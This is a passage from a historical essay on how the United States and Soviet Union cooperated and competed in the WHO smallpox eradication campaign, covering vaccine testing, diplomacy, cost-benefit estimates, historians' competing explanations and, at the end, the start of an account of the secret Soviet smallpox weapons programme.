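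The WHO had no laboratories of its own, so it arranged for the Connaught laboratories in Toronto, Canada, and the National Institute of Public Health in Bilthoven, the Netherlands, to test vaccine. Both countries were American allies, and the Soviet Union could have objected to their laboratories judging Soviet vaccine. But producers could check the results themselves. When a producer's figures differed from Bilthoven's, the test was repeated. Bilthoven also supplied a reference vaccine of known strength that laboratories could use to check their own methods.

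From 1968 the unit asked every producer of vaccine for the campaign to send samples regularly, including those whose governments gave vaccine directly to other countries, but it could not force them to comply. Arita found a quicker heat test. He compared results for 139 batches, and every batch that stayed strong enough after an hour at 100 °C also passed the four-week test. The share of batches that met the standard rose from 36% in 1967 to 82% in 1970 and 94% in 1973.

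The unit most visibly treated the two superpowers as equals in March 1968, when it convened vaccine experts from the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Czechoslovakia. The experts met in Geneva, then visited the Moscow Research Institute for Viral Preparations and, after that, Wyeth Laboratories in Philadelphia. At both, they watched vaccine being made and examined the production data. Britain's Lister Institute, the technical leader in the field, refused a visit because it sold vaccine and wanted to protect its trade secrets. It did let its head of vaccine production advise the group. Commercial interests were a bigger obstacle here than the Cold War. The experts agreed on a manual of simple production methods, which the unit sent to any laboratory that wanted it.

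The unit also took over distributing vaccine donated to the WHO. It rented cold storage in Geneva, kept charts of what each country would need, and sent vaccine by air on request. In 1972 smallpox spread through Iran, Iraq and Syria, which together asked for 17 million doses. When the outbreak reached Yugoslavia, the unit sent everything it had left, about half a million doses, and appealed to donors for more.

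### The weak Soviet batches

A few Soviet batches tested before 1971 failed to meet the WHO's standard, which worried the unit because the Soviet Union was its largest supplier. The official history does not specify their faults. Of the faults that the two testing centres found between 1967 and 1972, 47% concerned strength when made, 43% heat stability and 10% bacteria, so the Soviet batches were most likely too weak, either from the start or after heating. Weak vaccine was dangerous because health workers could record people as vaccinated when they had no protection.

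Henderson dealt with the problem in private. In October 1968 he sent a confidential memorandum to Raška, then the director of communicable diseases. The memorandum described relations with the Soviets as "most satisfactory" and advised that any problems could be "resolved quietly and effectively" with "time and persistence" and should "not be openly discussed". Henderson worked with Venediktov and other Soviet officials on quality controls, and after an intensive review of procedures, Soviet vaccine regularly met the standard. The official history does not date the review, but the failures seem to have ended by about 1971, four years after the survey.

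Other large donors had this problem too. A few Swiss batches failed in 1972 and some Canadian ones in 1974, and some early American vaccine for jet injectors was too weak. The WHO told the Canadian and American producers about the faults too, and they quickly corrected them.

Discretion was also a habit at the WHO. Bhattacharya and Campani describe how headquarters staff in the mid-1960s cut criticism of Afghanistan's commitment to eradication from draft reports because they feared losing support. So the unit probably treated the Soviets much as it treated others, though the memorandum shows that Henderson took particular care with them. But secrecy meant that a health ministry might keep using weak vaccine it had received directly from Moscow, unless the unit also warned the ministry privately.

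### Staff and specimens

Most of the programme's doctors and operations officers were on loan from their governments or hired specially for it. Any government could have used such loans to reward favourites or place agents abroad. Manela records that Henderson and his Soviet counterparts vetted Soviet candidates together, but gives no example of a rejection.

The unit also assessed staff after they had started work. It expected all smallpox staff to spend at least a third of their time in the field, and checked their daily diaries where necessary. Over several years, the WHO moved some of the less effective people to other programmes or let their contracts lapse.

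Some of the Soviet specialists were clearly valuable. Ladnyi, then a WHO adviser in Nairobi, helped organise trials of the bifurcated needle, which Benjamin Rubin had invented at Wyeth. Nelja Maltseva of the Moscow institute advised vaccine laboratories in several countries. Henderson, quoted in Spokane Public Radio's *Tribute* (2016), later listed "young field epidemiologists" among the critical Soviet contributions.

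Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the diagnostic work. When health workers were unsure whether a patient had smallpox, they could send a specimen to Geneva in a WHO kit. Once a week the unit flew the specimens it had received to one of the two laboratories, alternating between them. The laboratory sent its results to Geneva by telex or telephone, and the unit passed them on, so governments never had to ask either superpower for a diagnosis.

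According to the official history, specimens alternated between the two laboratories to avoid overburdening either one. The alternation also gave the two countries equal standing, whether or not anyone intended this. It did not let the laboratories check each other's work, because each week's specimens went to only one of them. It also sent live smallpox virus to both countries at a time when each suspected the other of using such research to develop weapons, as the Russian virologist Lev Sandakhchiev recalled in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*.

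Staff in Geneva handled the specimens casually. Celia Sands, a secretary, unpacked them at an ordinary desk in an open room. Some arrived in envelopes or small boxes that were only partly sealed. Her main protection was a yearly vaccination, and nobody in the office caught smallpox.

### Delegations and embassies

Before each Assembly, Henderson briefed the American and Soviet delegations separately on the programme's progress. He relied on them to keep smallpox on the agenda, which gave him a chance to raise problems and embarrass delegates from endemic countries that were doing too little. The unit was willing to expose a poor country's slow progress in front of other governments, but it discussed weak vaccine from the Soviet Union, its main supplier, in confidence.

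Public embarrassment had limited effect, however, because about 80% of the delegates at the 1967 Assembly came from health ministries, which were often politically weak. A delegate might sincerely promise a vaccination campaign and then fail to get the money from the planning department at home.

Manela writes that Henderson used American and Soviet diplomats in endemic countries to press uncooperative health officials in national governments and the WHO's regional offices. These diplomats could reach officials whom the Assembly could not, which partly made up for the unit's lack of authority over the regional offices.

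Henderson told the American broadcaster VOA (2009) that the Soviet embassy had passed on reports of smallpox cases Somalia was hiding. Somalia was a Soviet ally until late 1977, so Soviet diplomats there were well placed to hear about such cases, and passing on the information could have annoyed a friendly government. This is again Henderson's recollection, and it is an example of the embassy supplying information, not applying pressure.

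### How neutral was the unit?

The unit's chief, Henderson, was not a neutral figure, since he stayed on the CDC's payroll for all eleven years. The unit's methods also owed a lot to the United States. Its 1967 handbook for field staff was adapted from a manual written the year before for the American programme in western and central Africa, and the CDC ran the only specialised training course in the early years.

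Other arrangements balanced this. Soviet doctors worked in the unit, the Moscow laboratory had the same standing as Atlanta's, and Soviet and American vaccine had to meet the same standard. The unit is better described as acceptable to both governments than as neutral. The Soviet government could see how Henderson's office treated its vaccine and its people, and could have stopped the donations at any time.

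How smoothly this went is harder to judge, because most of the evidence comes from Henderson. In the 2008 interview in the WHO's Bulletin, he said both superpowers had "cooperated fully". In the passage quoted by Spokane Public Radio, he praised the Soviet vaccine as "high-quality" without mentioning the early failures. He was also not always a reliable witness about himself. He maintained that he had taken the Geneva job only under duress, but Manela cites other evidence, including an interview with the former CDC director David Sencer, that he wanted the job and manoeuvred skilfully to get it.

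Manela suspects that Henderson overstated the harmony and finds the relationship "more fraught and fragile" in the documents. This is plausible, but Manela gives few examples beyond the dispute over the appointment and the trouble with vaccine. The 1968 memorandum supports both views. Henderson was already calling relations "most satisfactory" in this confidential paper, when he had less reason to make them sound good than he did thirty years later. But he also told colleagues to keep quiet about problems, which he probably would not have done if he had thought the relationship could easily survive public criticism. His advice also helps explain why the published record shows so little friction.

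The official history does not settle how the Americans and Soviets got along, because Henderson and Ladnyi both helped write it. It is more trustworthy on batch tests and staff lists.

Manela argues that the WHO could take credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other, but the evidence for this is also only indirect. Johnson did not mention the Soviet Union in his 1965 pledge, which is consistent with the argument. Henderson did credit the Soviets, but he did so as a WHO official. That may have been easier for him than for an American president, and may have done Washington little harm.

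Henderson remembered only one occasion when Cold War politics intruded. Late in the campaign, a Swedish doctor working as a consultant circulated a passage from *The First Circle*, a novel by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, about the importance of the "final inch" in any scientific work. The phrase caught on among staff searching for the last cases in the Horn of Africa. But Ladnyi, the Soviet co-author of the programme's final report, insisted on leaving out both the quotation and Solzhenitsyn's name. The novel is about imprisoned scientists who work for Stalin's regime in return for better conditions, which Manela thinks was an uncomfortable subject for Soviet epidemiologists. Ladnyi may also have had little choice, since a Soviet official could have expected trouble at home for signing a report that quoted Solzhenitsyn.

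Henderson called this "the only real failure in a highly satisfactory collaboration between the superpowers". That is hard to accept literally, because the Soviets had protested his appointment and the problems with the vaccine took years to fix. But the dispute came after the last case of smallpox, and the programme lost only a quotation by giving way.

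## Did eradication pay for each superpower on its own?

The United States would have gained from smallpox eradication even if it had provided all the foreign aid to the campaign. The same was probably true of the Soviet Union, although the evidence is much thinner. Yet both countries underfunded the campaign for years.

### The country that does least

Smallpox eradication was a global public good, a benefit that nobody can keep from others and that does not shrink as more people enjoy it. Once the virus had stopped spreading, every country was safe from it, including those that had contributed nothing. Governments tend to spend too little on public goods because each can wait for others to pay, which economists call free riding.

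Eradication is also a weakest-link public good, meaning its supply depends on the party that does least. Miller, Barrett and Henderson illustrate this with polio in *Control and Eradication*. By 2004 the world had spent more than $3 billion on eradicating it. Then local leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano pulled out of a vaccination drive, claiming that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and sterility drugs. Polio spread to nine countries that had been free of it.

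Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), derives the weakest-link problem from a standard model of epidemics. Suppose one patient would infect R0 people in a population without immunity. If vaccination protects a share p of the population, the patient infects only (1 − p) × R0 people. The disease dies out once that number falls below 1, or when p exceeds 1 − 1/R0. Polio has an R0 of about 6, so a country must protect about 83% of its people. Smallpox has an especially low R0, so its threshold is lower. But every country where the disease can persist has to pass the threshold separately, and eradication fails if one of them falls short, even if the world average is high.

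### Eradication as a game between states

Whether governments will make the effort depends on what each of them gains. Barrett, in *Eradication versus control* (2004), distinguishes four situations:

- Eradication costs the world more than it is worth, and governments settle for controlling the disease.
- Every country gains from eliminating the disease at home whatever the others do, so eradication happens without any agreement.
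- Each country gains from eliminating the disease only if all the others do. Governments then need assurance about one another, but nobody has to force them.
- The world as a whole gains, but the last infected country would lose by finishing the job. Somebody then has to force it or pay it.

There is a real danger that the last country with a disease will hold out, because it considers only its own gain from eradication, and its risk of importing the disease falls as its neighbours succeed. Ethiopia, the last endemic country, had the mild form of smallpox. *Lessons and Benefits*, the closing chapter of the WHO's official history, notes that countries with this form tended to give the disease a low priority. Foreign donors largely overcame this problem by paying for helicopters and much else.

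Most countries where smallpox was endemic had enough reason to want it gone. Miller and colleagues cite an estimate that the campaign cost India about $17 million a year, while eradication was worth about $150 million a year to the country. India had tried to eliminate the disease but failed because it lacked organisation and an effective strategy. Barrett therefore concludes that assurance was not enough, and that countries with money and expertise had to help those without.

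The superpowers had already stopped transmission at home, so the remaining question was who would pay for this help. Barrett asks whether a rich country would still gain if it paid the full cost alone. If so, the fear that others might not pay is no reason to refuse.

### What the United States saved

CSIS compares the $32 million that the United States eventually spent on eradication abroad with the $15–20 million a year it was spending on smallpox control at home. By that comparison, the United States recovered its money between 19 months and just over two years after it stopped vaccinating. The $32 million was only the American contribution to a programme that cost about $298 million in total, including $98 million in international aid.

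The estimate of American savings was also far too low. David Sencer, then the CDC's director, and N. W. Axnick later calculated that protection against smallpox had cost the country $150.2 million in 1968. Giving 14.2 million vaccinations cost $92.8 million, or about $6.50 each. Time off work because of vaccination and its side effects cost another $41.7 million, and checks on international traffic and delays to ships cost $14.5 million. That year 8,024 people needed medical attention for complications from the vaccine, and nine died.

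Dividing various costs by the two estimates of annual savings gives the time it would take the United States to recover each cost:

| Cost to recover | Years, at $20 million a year | Years, at $150 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| American spending, $32 million | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| International aid as forecast in 1966, $48.5 million | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| International aid actually given, $98 million | 4.9 | 0.7 |
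| All spending, including by endemic countries, $298 million | 14.9 | 2.0 |

Even on the figures available in 1966, the United States could have paid for all the expected aid and recovered the money in about two and a half years. Karel Raška forecast that year that the developed countries would recover their extra spending within three years of eradication. His forecast was cautious, since those countries together stood to save much more than the United States alone.

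*Lessons and Benefits* repeats the claim that the United States recovers all its contributions every 26 days. This figure is hard to reproduce. At $150 million a year, the United States saves about $10.7 million in 26 days, less than half of the direct American aid that the same official history records. Two to three months is a better estimate.

### What the ratio of 400 to 1 measures

The most quoted figure for the return on smallpox eradication is for the whole world. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the benefits at more than 400 times the costs, and CSIS repeats this. Barrett's 2004 article shows how to arrive at such a number:

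1. Smallpox was costing the world about $1.35 billion a year in 1967, and eradication would save that sum every year for ever.
2. Barrett discounts future savings by 3% a year, which makes $1 a year for ever worth about $33 now. The savings are then worth $45 billion.
3. International spending on the campaign was about $100 million, so the ratio is 450 to 1.

The result depends heavily on which costs are counted. Miller and colleagues get 483 to 1 with slightly different figures, but only 159 to 1 once they include what the endemic countries spent. Barrett's 2003 paper gave about 90 to 1, probably by using a 5% discount rate and the full $298 million, which together produce almost exactly that ratio. All these ratios are so high that choosing among them hardly affects the case for eradication.

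But the global ratio is a poor measure of what either superpower stood to gain. About three-quarters of the $1.35 billion is economic output that poor countries lost when people died of smallpox. The official history extrapolated this from an Indian study that implied a loss of about $825 per death. Industrialised countries accounted for only about $350 million a year.

Barrett calculates a benefit-cost ratio of 50 to 1 for the United States. Saving $150 million a year forever was worth about $5 billion, while the entire international bill was $100 million. With the old estimate of $20 million a year, the ratio would still be about 7 to 1. These ratios are somewhat too high because they ignore the delay before a country could safely stop vaccinating. At a 3% discount rate, waiting ten years would reduce the value of the savings by about a quarter, which is not nearly enough to change the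 conclusion.

### What the Soviet Union saved

None of these histories gives a Soviet figure for the cost of protection against smallpox, so any estimate has to rely on figures from other countries. *Lessons and Benefits* assumes that industrialised countries other than the United States spent 25 cents a person each year. For the Soviet population of about 235 million, that comes to about $59 million a year. A lower estimate can be based on Czechoslovakia, which put the cost of its routine vaccination at $1 million a year, according to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*. The Soviet Union had about 16 times as many people, so at the same rate it would have spent about $16 million a year.

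The vaccine the Soviet Union gave from 1967 to 1979 was worth perhaps $28–38 million at the usual cost of production. It also paid about 14% of the WHO's regular budget, which adds roughly $5 million. The Soviet Union would have recovered these costs in less than nine months if it saved $59 million a year, or in two to three years if it saved $16 million a year. Even if it had paid the entire $98 million in international aid, it would have recovered the money in about six years on the lower estimate. Eradication therefore probably paid for the Soviet Union on its own too, but the margin is much less certain than for the United States.

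The Soviet savings would have been in rubles, not the convertible currencies the WHO needed. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme* notes that countries short of convertible currency were likely to oppose a larger WHO budget, which may help explain the Soviet position in 1966.

### Why did neither pay for it all before 1967?

Many experts doubted that anyone could eradicate smallpox, and malaria eradication, which Miller and colleagues say cost more than $2 billion, was failing. Even so, a one-in-ten chance of success would have justified the expense for the United States, which on the 1966 figures would have been risking $48.5 million for savings worth about $670 million. Governments did have some reason to distrust the WHO's estimate of the aid required, which had risen from $10 million in 1963 to $28 million in 1965 and $48.5 million in 1966.

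Doubts about feasibility also cannot explain why funding remained short after the quick success in western and central Africa. Henderson, quoted by Barrett, recalled that all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the programme's first seven years.

Free riding is a more complicated explanation. Barrett argues that, in theory, smallpox eradication should not have been vulnerable to it, because a country that would gain even if it paid the whole bill has no reason to let the campaign fail. But if this was true of both superpowers, each could hope that the other would pay. Barrett's 2004 article suggests that the United States may have been holding out for other contributors, partly because it thought countries that shared the benefits should share the costs. *Smallpox and Global Governance*, which summarises Barrett's work, also stresses free riding.

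Both governments argued for less than the full smallpox budget in 1966, which partly fits free riding. But they may only have shared the industrialised countries' general dislike of larger United Nations budgets, and a government set on free riding is unlikely to have helped India so generously before the Intensified Programme began.

Barrett's other explanation is more convincing. The savings were large in total but spread thinly across each country, so nobody opposed eradication or lobbied hard for it. In the United States, much of the benefit would go to workers, employers and shipping companies, not to the agencies that would have to pay for foreign aid. The US government also did not know how large the savings were, because Sencer and Axnick did not publish their study until 1973. *Lessons and Benefits* adds that governments usually planned three to five years ahead, while eradication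 was expected to take ten, and that patients thank politicians for treatment more readily than for prevention.

The United States was reluctant partly because it was attached to malaria eradication. CSIS writes that Washington saw smallpox eradication as a Soviet initiative and worried that it would compete with the malaria campaign. That worry is consistent with the American silence of 1959, but it had weakened much by 1963, when an American delegate was asking for more smallpox money. Concern for the malaria campaign explains little about the Soviet Union, which had been pressing the WHO to do more about smallpox all along.

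Besides money, eradication required the consent and effort of the endemic countries, which the WHO could not compel to take part. Henderson told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization (2008) that no single country could have carried out the programme. Barrett's calculation is consistent with this, because it shows only that the United States would have gained from paying for the aid, not that the United States could have done the work itself.

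India's first campaign failed despite American money and Soviet vaccine, so full funding would not necessarily have brought success much sooner. More money before 1967 would probably have bought more mass vaccination that missed the people most at risk. It might also have paid for advisers and research that could have exposed the mistake earlier, so the delay still did some harm. But the return on extra spending was almost certainly lower in 1960 than the later ratios suggest.

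### How much trust did the cooperation need?

The superpowers needed very little trust in each other to contribute. If the Soviet Union had stopped sending vaccine, the campaign would have been slower or cost the United States more, but the United States would still have had good reason to continue. Giving vaccine or money did not make either country more vulnerable to the other, as giving up weapons would have. Each could also stop giving at any time if it thought the campaign was failing.

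Stopping vaccination at home required much more trust, because people would gradually lose their protection. Every government had to believe that smallpox had disappeared from every other country, and some governments had concealed cases in the past. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, 22 international commissions visited 63 countries to check, each at least two years after its last known case. In 1974 Indonesia told its commission that it could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most other countries did the same. The WHO deliberately included sceptical scientists on the commissions. Both superpowers' savings depended on this work, because a government that did not believe smallpox was gone would have kept paying for vaccination.

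## Did the rivalry help or hinder the cooperation?

Both superpowers stood to save money from eradication in 1959, as they did in 1967, so the savings cannot explain why they took so long to back the same programme or why each gave most of its help separately. Historians disagree about whether the Cold War hindered the cooperation or produced it.

### The competing explanations

In a 1998 article, Henderson called eradication "a Cold War victory", meaning a joint victory of scientists over politics. The bacteriologist Hans Zinsser had expressed a similar idea in 1935, long before the campaign, in a book that health workers often cited as an inspiration. He wrote that cooperation against epidemics "placidly continues, however hostile or competitive other relationships may become". More recently, Hotez (2017) suggests in *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* that the two countries'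 history of scientific collaboration could help them ease tensions over Ukraine and Syria.

Manela argues instead that the rivalry, paradoxically, helped produce the superpowers' most successful collaboration, because competing for poor countries led them to take an interest in those countries. Once leaders on both sides had approved the programme, they largely forgot about it and left it to mid-level officials such as Henderson and Venediktov. These officials shared what Manela calls a "high modernist" outlook, the belief that modern science would lift poor countries out of disease and poverty, whatever their economic system. Johnson appealed to this belief when he hoped for a struggle "not of man against man, but of man against nature".

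CSIS, in its study with the Brookings Institution, agrees that the Cold War first blocked the cooperation and then drove it. It credits the success to the WHO's role as go-between, each superpower's own interest in eradication, and the freedom of health experts to work without much political interference. Reinhardt puts the United States at the centre and treats the programme as an exercise of American power.

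Bhattacharya and Campani object to all histories centred on the superpowers. They consider Manela's more rounded than most, but point out that even Manela attributes the success to American money and expertise combined with Soviet vaccine. They think such accounts obscure the role of the endemic countries' governments, which often set the terms on which foreigners could help. They blame this partly on historians' reliance on a handful of American participants, and complain that few have used even Arita's memoir, though it is available in English.

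### What competitive cooperation should look like

In competitive cooperation, two sides work towards a common end, and each contributes partly to gain standing against the other. Manela uses a similar term, "competitive coexistence", for how the superpowers behaved in poor countries generally. CSIS describes much the same behaviour without naming it.

If the superpowers were cooperating in this way, they should have behaved as follows:

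- They gave separately, so that each recipient knew whom to thank.
- They claimed credit in public.
- They favoured countries whose loyalty was in doubt, since firm allies needed less persuading.
- They did little fieldwork together, because joint teams would have blurred the credit.

The United States and the Soviet Union gave separately, but this is weak evidence of rivalry because other donors also liked to control their gifts. Denmark, Norway and Sweden paid for smallpox work in India and Bangladesh out of money they had already set aside for aid to those countries. They passed it through the WHO's Special Account for administrative convenience, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. CSIS mentions that programmes funded by the American aid agency, AID, had to use equipment made in the United States. A government that wanted to support its own manufacturers had reason to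 run its own programme even without the Cold War.

Both governments claimed credit early on. In 1957 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said that working through the UN earned his country "credit for practicing altruism instead of power politics". When Johnson made his pledge in May 1965, the American delegation in Geneva announced it with some fanfare and cabled Washington that the Assembly had "displayed keen interest". By then, Soviet delegates had been reminding the Assembly of their country's part for years.

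The Science History Institute gives a different account of 1966, in which the State Department did not want to appear to be cooperating with Moscow and told its delegates to support a smallpox budget without openly supporting eradication. This is hard to believe, because the president had publicly endorsed eradication a year earlier and the delegates then argued for a smaller budget than the WHO had proposed.

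By the end, the WHO was claiming most of the credit. It hired a public information officer, partly because countries would not stop vaccinating unless people believed that smallpox was gone. In 1980 a writer in *Science* joked that the WHO had announced eradication so often that only the Nobel Peace Prize committee could "break the chain of transmission". This fits Manela's suggestion that the superpowers could let the WHO take credit that neither would have given the other. But they may also have lost interest in the credit, since Manela finds that their leaders paid the programme little attention after approving it.

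### Did the gifts go to contested countries?

Historians often describe health aid as a contest for the non-aligned countries, which belonged to neither Cold War alliance. *A critical assessment of the ideological underpinnings of current practice* takes this view of international health after 1945. The smallpox gifts only partly fit this view. Diplomacy explains some of the first Soviet offers, but India, which received the most Soviet vaccine, would also have been the obvious choice for a donor interested only in the disease.

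The American gifts are more informative. Before 1967, the United States supported smallpox campaigns in India and in two countries with friendly governments, Bolivia and Iran. In western and central Africa, it helped a whole block of neighbouring countries. American diplomats may have welcomed the chance to please so many governments at once, but they did not choose the countries individually.

In the 1970s the United States helped fund eradication in the last two countries with smallpox, Ethiopia and Somalia. It paid for helicopters in Ethiopia, an old American ally that moved towards Moscow in the three years after its army overthrew the emperor in 1974. It also contributed in Somalia, then a Soviet ally, after smallpox returned there in 1976. The location of the last cases is enough to explain these choices, although an official who wanted influence could also have justified them, since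 both countries were changing sides or soon would.

### Did Americans and Soviets work together in the field?

Where a superpower ran its own programme, as the United States did in western and central Africa, there was little joint fieldwork.

In the programmes that the WHO supported, by contrast, people from both alliances worked side by side. Manela lists Russians, Swiss, Czechs, Egyptians, Indians and Pakistanis among the staff and consultants, and CSIS counts 73 nationalities. According to CDC Connects, the staff magazine of the American CDC, Jason Weisfeld of the CDC and Karl Markvart of Czechoslovakia led the WHO team that dealt with the last natural case, in Somalia. Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia nine years earlier to keep it in the Soviet bloc, so its government could hardly have lent Markvart without Moscow's tolerance.

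Competitive cooperation describes the two governments' direct gifts fairly well but the WHO's own operations badly. When a government lent a doctor to the WHO, it gave up most of the credit and most of its say over where the doctor worked and with whom. Both governments were willing to do this, which suggests that prestige was only one of the things they wanted.

### How well do the other explanations hold up?

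Henderson's explanation accounts well for the daily work, but not for the timing. If disease control had stood above politics, the Soviet Union would probably not have stayed away from the WHO for eight years. American scientists were recommending smallpox eradication by 1962, but the White House took it up only when it needed something to announce for International Cooperation Year. The scientists' good relations also did little to improve relations between their governments. The international commission certified eradication in December 1979, the same month that Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. This case gives little support to Hotez's hope that vaccine science can ease wider tensions.

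The three factors that CSIS names were all important, but they were already present in 1959. The WHO existed, both countries were paying to keep smallpox out, and their health experts were free to meet. Yet the United States stayed silent for four years and made no large commitment for six. The factors explain why cooperation was possible, but not why it began when it did. CSIS also links the programme to détente, the easing of Cold War tension, but historians usually date détente from the end of the 1960s, after both governments had committed themselves.

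The Science History Institute attributes the American change of mind to worries about imported smallpox. It describes a boy with the disease who flew from Brazil to New York and took a train to Toronto, and a woman from Ghana whose suspected smallpox set off a search for her contacts across Washington, though she turned out not to have it. Such scares may well have helped the eradication effort, but the Institute dates the change of mind to 1966, a year after Johnson's pledge.

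Manela's claim about mid-level officials is convincing for the United States. David Sencer, the CDC's director, decided that his duty to protect Americans' health required putting staff and money into eradicating smallpox in Bangladesh, and few people in Washington asked questions. The claim is less certain for the Soviet Union, whose Central Committee had discussed health aid in detail in 1959, when it approved supplies for the malaria programme. Venediktov's remark that "we have checked you out" also suggests people outside the health ministry took an interest in Henderson.

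Shared faith in science helps explain why American and Soviet officials understood each other so easily, but it cannot explain much more. Both governments had the same faith when they were backing different campaigns, and their shared belief in eradicating malaria did not lead to a similar partnership.

Reinhardt's explanation is strongest for the American programme in western and central Africa and weakest for the 1966 World Health Assembly, where a group of mostly poor countries outvoted the United States on the smallpox budget. Manela found that this "third world self-assertion" disconcerted American diplomats. The United States ended up leading a larger WHO programme than it had asked for.

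### The endemic countries' terms

Brazil is a good example of Bhattacharya and Campani's point. Like the superpowers, it evidently sought international standing. In 1956 its president, Juscelino Kubitschek, said that smallpox was under control and that malaria, yaws, worms and tuberculosis mattered more. Two years later, after neighbouring countries had supported the Soviet proposal, he told Congress that eradication was both necessary and possible. The military government that seized power in 1964 wanted recognition abroad, and a visible smallpox campaign was one way to get it. The government signed an agreement with the WHO that October and put the campaign under tighter central control.

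Brazil set its own conditions for accepting help. In August 1966 Karel Raška suggested from Geneva that the WHO draw up separate plans for the central government and the states, and cite Pakistan as a precedent. Hector Acuña, who represented the WHO's regional office in Brazil, replied that this was impossible and warned him not to compare Brazil with Pakistan. The following year, Brazil let only three of the regional office's medical officers and one statistician join the campaign.

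Argentina, which confirmed 21 cases in 1966, was equally firm. It agreed in March 1967 to join the Intensified Programme but insisted on using the cheaper liquid vaccine that it made itself, although the WHO had asked it to use only freeze-dried vaccine. Argentina chose the liquid vaccine to save money, since it already knew the case for freeze-dried. In 1963 health ministers from the region had met under the Inter-American Development Bank to coordinate work across borders, and Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay planned to replace liquid vaccine with freeze-dried, according to *Smallpox and immunisation policies in Argentina*. The paper's account of the meeting mentions neither superpower.

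India tightly controlled its own smallpox campaign and had some influence over neighbouring Bhutan's. *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence* describes how Henderson challenged the WHO's regional office in New Delhi over smallpox in Bhutan, using figures that an investigator had gathered with the royal family's help. The office was annoyed and stalled for almost two years. At a meeting in late 1972, Bhutan's superintendent of health services, with Indian support, presented quite different figures and said that the country had recorded no outbreak between 1954 and 1966. Henderson had the support of both superpowers but still could not get his figures for Bhutan's past cases accepted.

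Endemic countries could also use their independence to do harm. Iran hid smallpox cases from 1970 to 1972, Iraq in 1971–72 and Somalia in 1976, so the WHO wrongly listed them as free of endemic smallpox. Governments also did not always speak for their people. Most people accepted vaccination, but vaccinators sometimes used force. Lawrence Brilliant, an American doctor on the Indian campaign, recalled leading a team that broke into a tribal leader's house at night and vaccinated him after a violent struggle. The man believed his religion required him to resist. In Dahomey and Togo, people in remote areas tended to distrust vaccinators because they associated officials with taxes and conscription. Researchers found that traditional beliefs explained little of the resistance there.

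Bhattacharya and Campani are therefore right that the superpowers could not dictate how countries fought smallpox. In a 2008 interview with the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, Henderson similarly called the WHO's staff "catalysts" and said the countries themselves did the job. But this objection mostly explains how campaigns ran and why they differed, not why two hostile governments supported them at the same time. It bears directly on their joint support only in 1966, when poor countries' votes committed both superpowers to paying more than they had wanted.

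### Would eradication have come sooner without the rivalry?

The obvious harm from the rivalry is the delay between the Soviet proposal and serious American support. If Washington held back because the idea was Soviet, the Cold War might have set eradication back by six or seven years.

That estimate is almost certainly too high. The United States had already opposed smallpox eradication in 1953, when a Canadian proposed it. By 1963 its delegates were asking for more money for smallpox, so coolness towards a Soviet idea can account for four years of the delay at most. The later delay had more to do with Candau's doubts and the rich countries' dislike of larger United Nations budgets.

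An earlier American commitment would not have saved all four years either, because campaigns then relied on mass vaccination, often with weak vaccine. Perhaps the rivalry delayed eradication by a year or two, though nobody can be precise about this.

The benefits are just as uncertain. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* attributes the rapid progress of 1967 mainly to the WHO's larger budget and staff and to the American programme in Africa. No document in these histories shows either government raising its smallpox contribution because the other had done so, although between 1965 and 1967 Johnson made his pledge and announced the African programme, and Moscow then resumed giving vaccine through the WHO. In the budget debate of 1966, both governments argued for less spending.

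Soviet vaccine donations also fell after the Americans joined. The Soviet Union gave about 117 million doses a year from 1961 to 1966, and about 73 million a year, including gifts through the WHO, from 1967 to 1979. India was making more of its own vaccine by then, so the fall does not prove that Moscow had lost interest. But if the two countries had been competing to give more, Soviet donations would have risen. The clearest case of one superpower giving more to match the other was in 1959, and it concerned malaria.

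Rivalry probably helped less directly, by giving both governments a reason to care about health in poor countries. Without the rivalry, the Soviet Union would still have wanted to stop smallpox from entering from Afghanistan and Iran, but it might not have sent so much vaccine to India and Burma. The United States might have had a much smaller aid programme in Africa for Henderson to redirect.

Someone might have started a global campaign against smallpox even without the rivalry. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith remarked, "Having vaccine, we identified smallpox", and the Americas had begun a regional campaign in 1950 for reasons that had little to do with the Soviet Union. Manela answers that the vaccine had existed for a long time without leading to a global campaign. By the mid-1960s, though, many newly independent countries had joined the WHO, and most wanted help with disease. They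 would have pressed for a larger programme even if the superpowers had been on good terms, but they could not have paid for it themselves.

On balance, the rivalry probably brought eradication forward, because the vaccine and money it encouraged saved more time than the year or two it may have added. It helped mostly at the start. Direct aid from governments and other donors, about 93% of it American or Soviet, made up more than half of international spending on the campaign from 1967 to 1970. That share fell to a fifth by 1973 and 2% in 1976, though the United States was by then giving money for Ethiopia through the WHO. When the campaign in India proved much harder than expected, Sweden, which belonged to neither alliance, gave more than $9 million between 1974 and 1976. Sweden, Norway and Denmark together gave over $5 million more for Bangladesh.

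## What does the secret Soviet smallpox weapons programme change?

While the Soviet Union was one of the eradication campaign's two main sponsors and was making vaccine for it, the Soviet military was secretly working on smallpox as a weapon. That work had begun by the 1960s, and from 1975 it violated a treaty that the Soviet Union had ratified. Eradication still succeeded, but it made the weapons programme more dangerous because it led other countries to stop vaccinating.

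### What is established, and on whose word

The Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme from about 1928. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) describes how the defence ministry took over an institute at Zagorsk, near Moscow, in 1954. The institute's scientists first worked on better immunisation against smallpox. In the 1960s the ministry ordered them to develop weapons from viruses, including smallpox.

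This was legal at the time, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of such weapons. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which also banned developing, producing and stockpiling them, and ratified it in 1975. Meanwhile it was expanding its biological weapons programme. By the late 1980s some 60,000 people worked in the programme, many of them for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug producer. There is no reliable figure for how many worked on smallpox alone.

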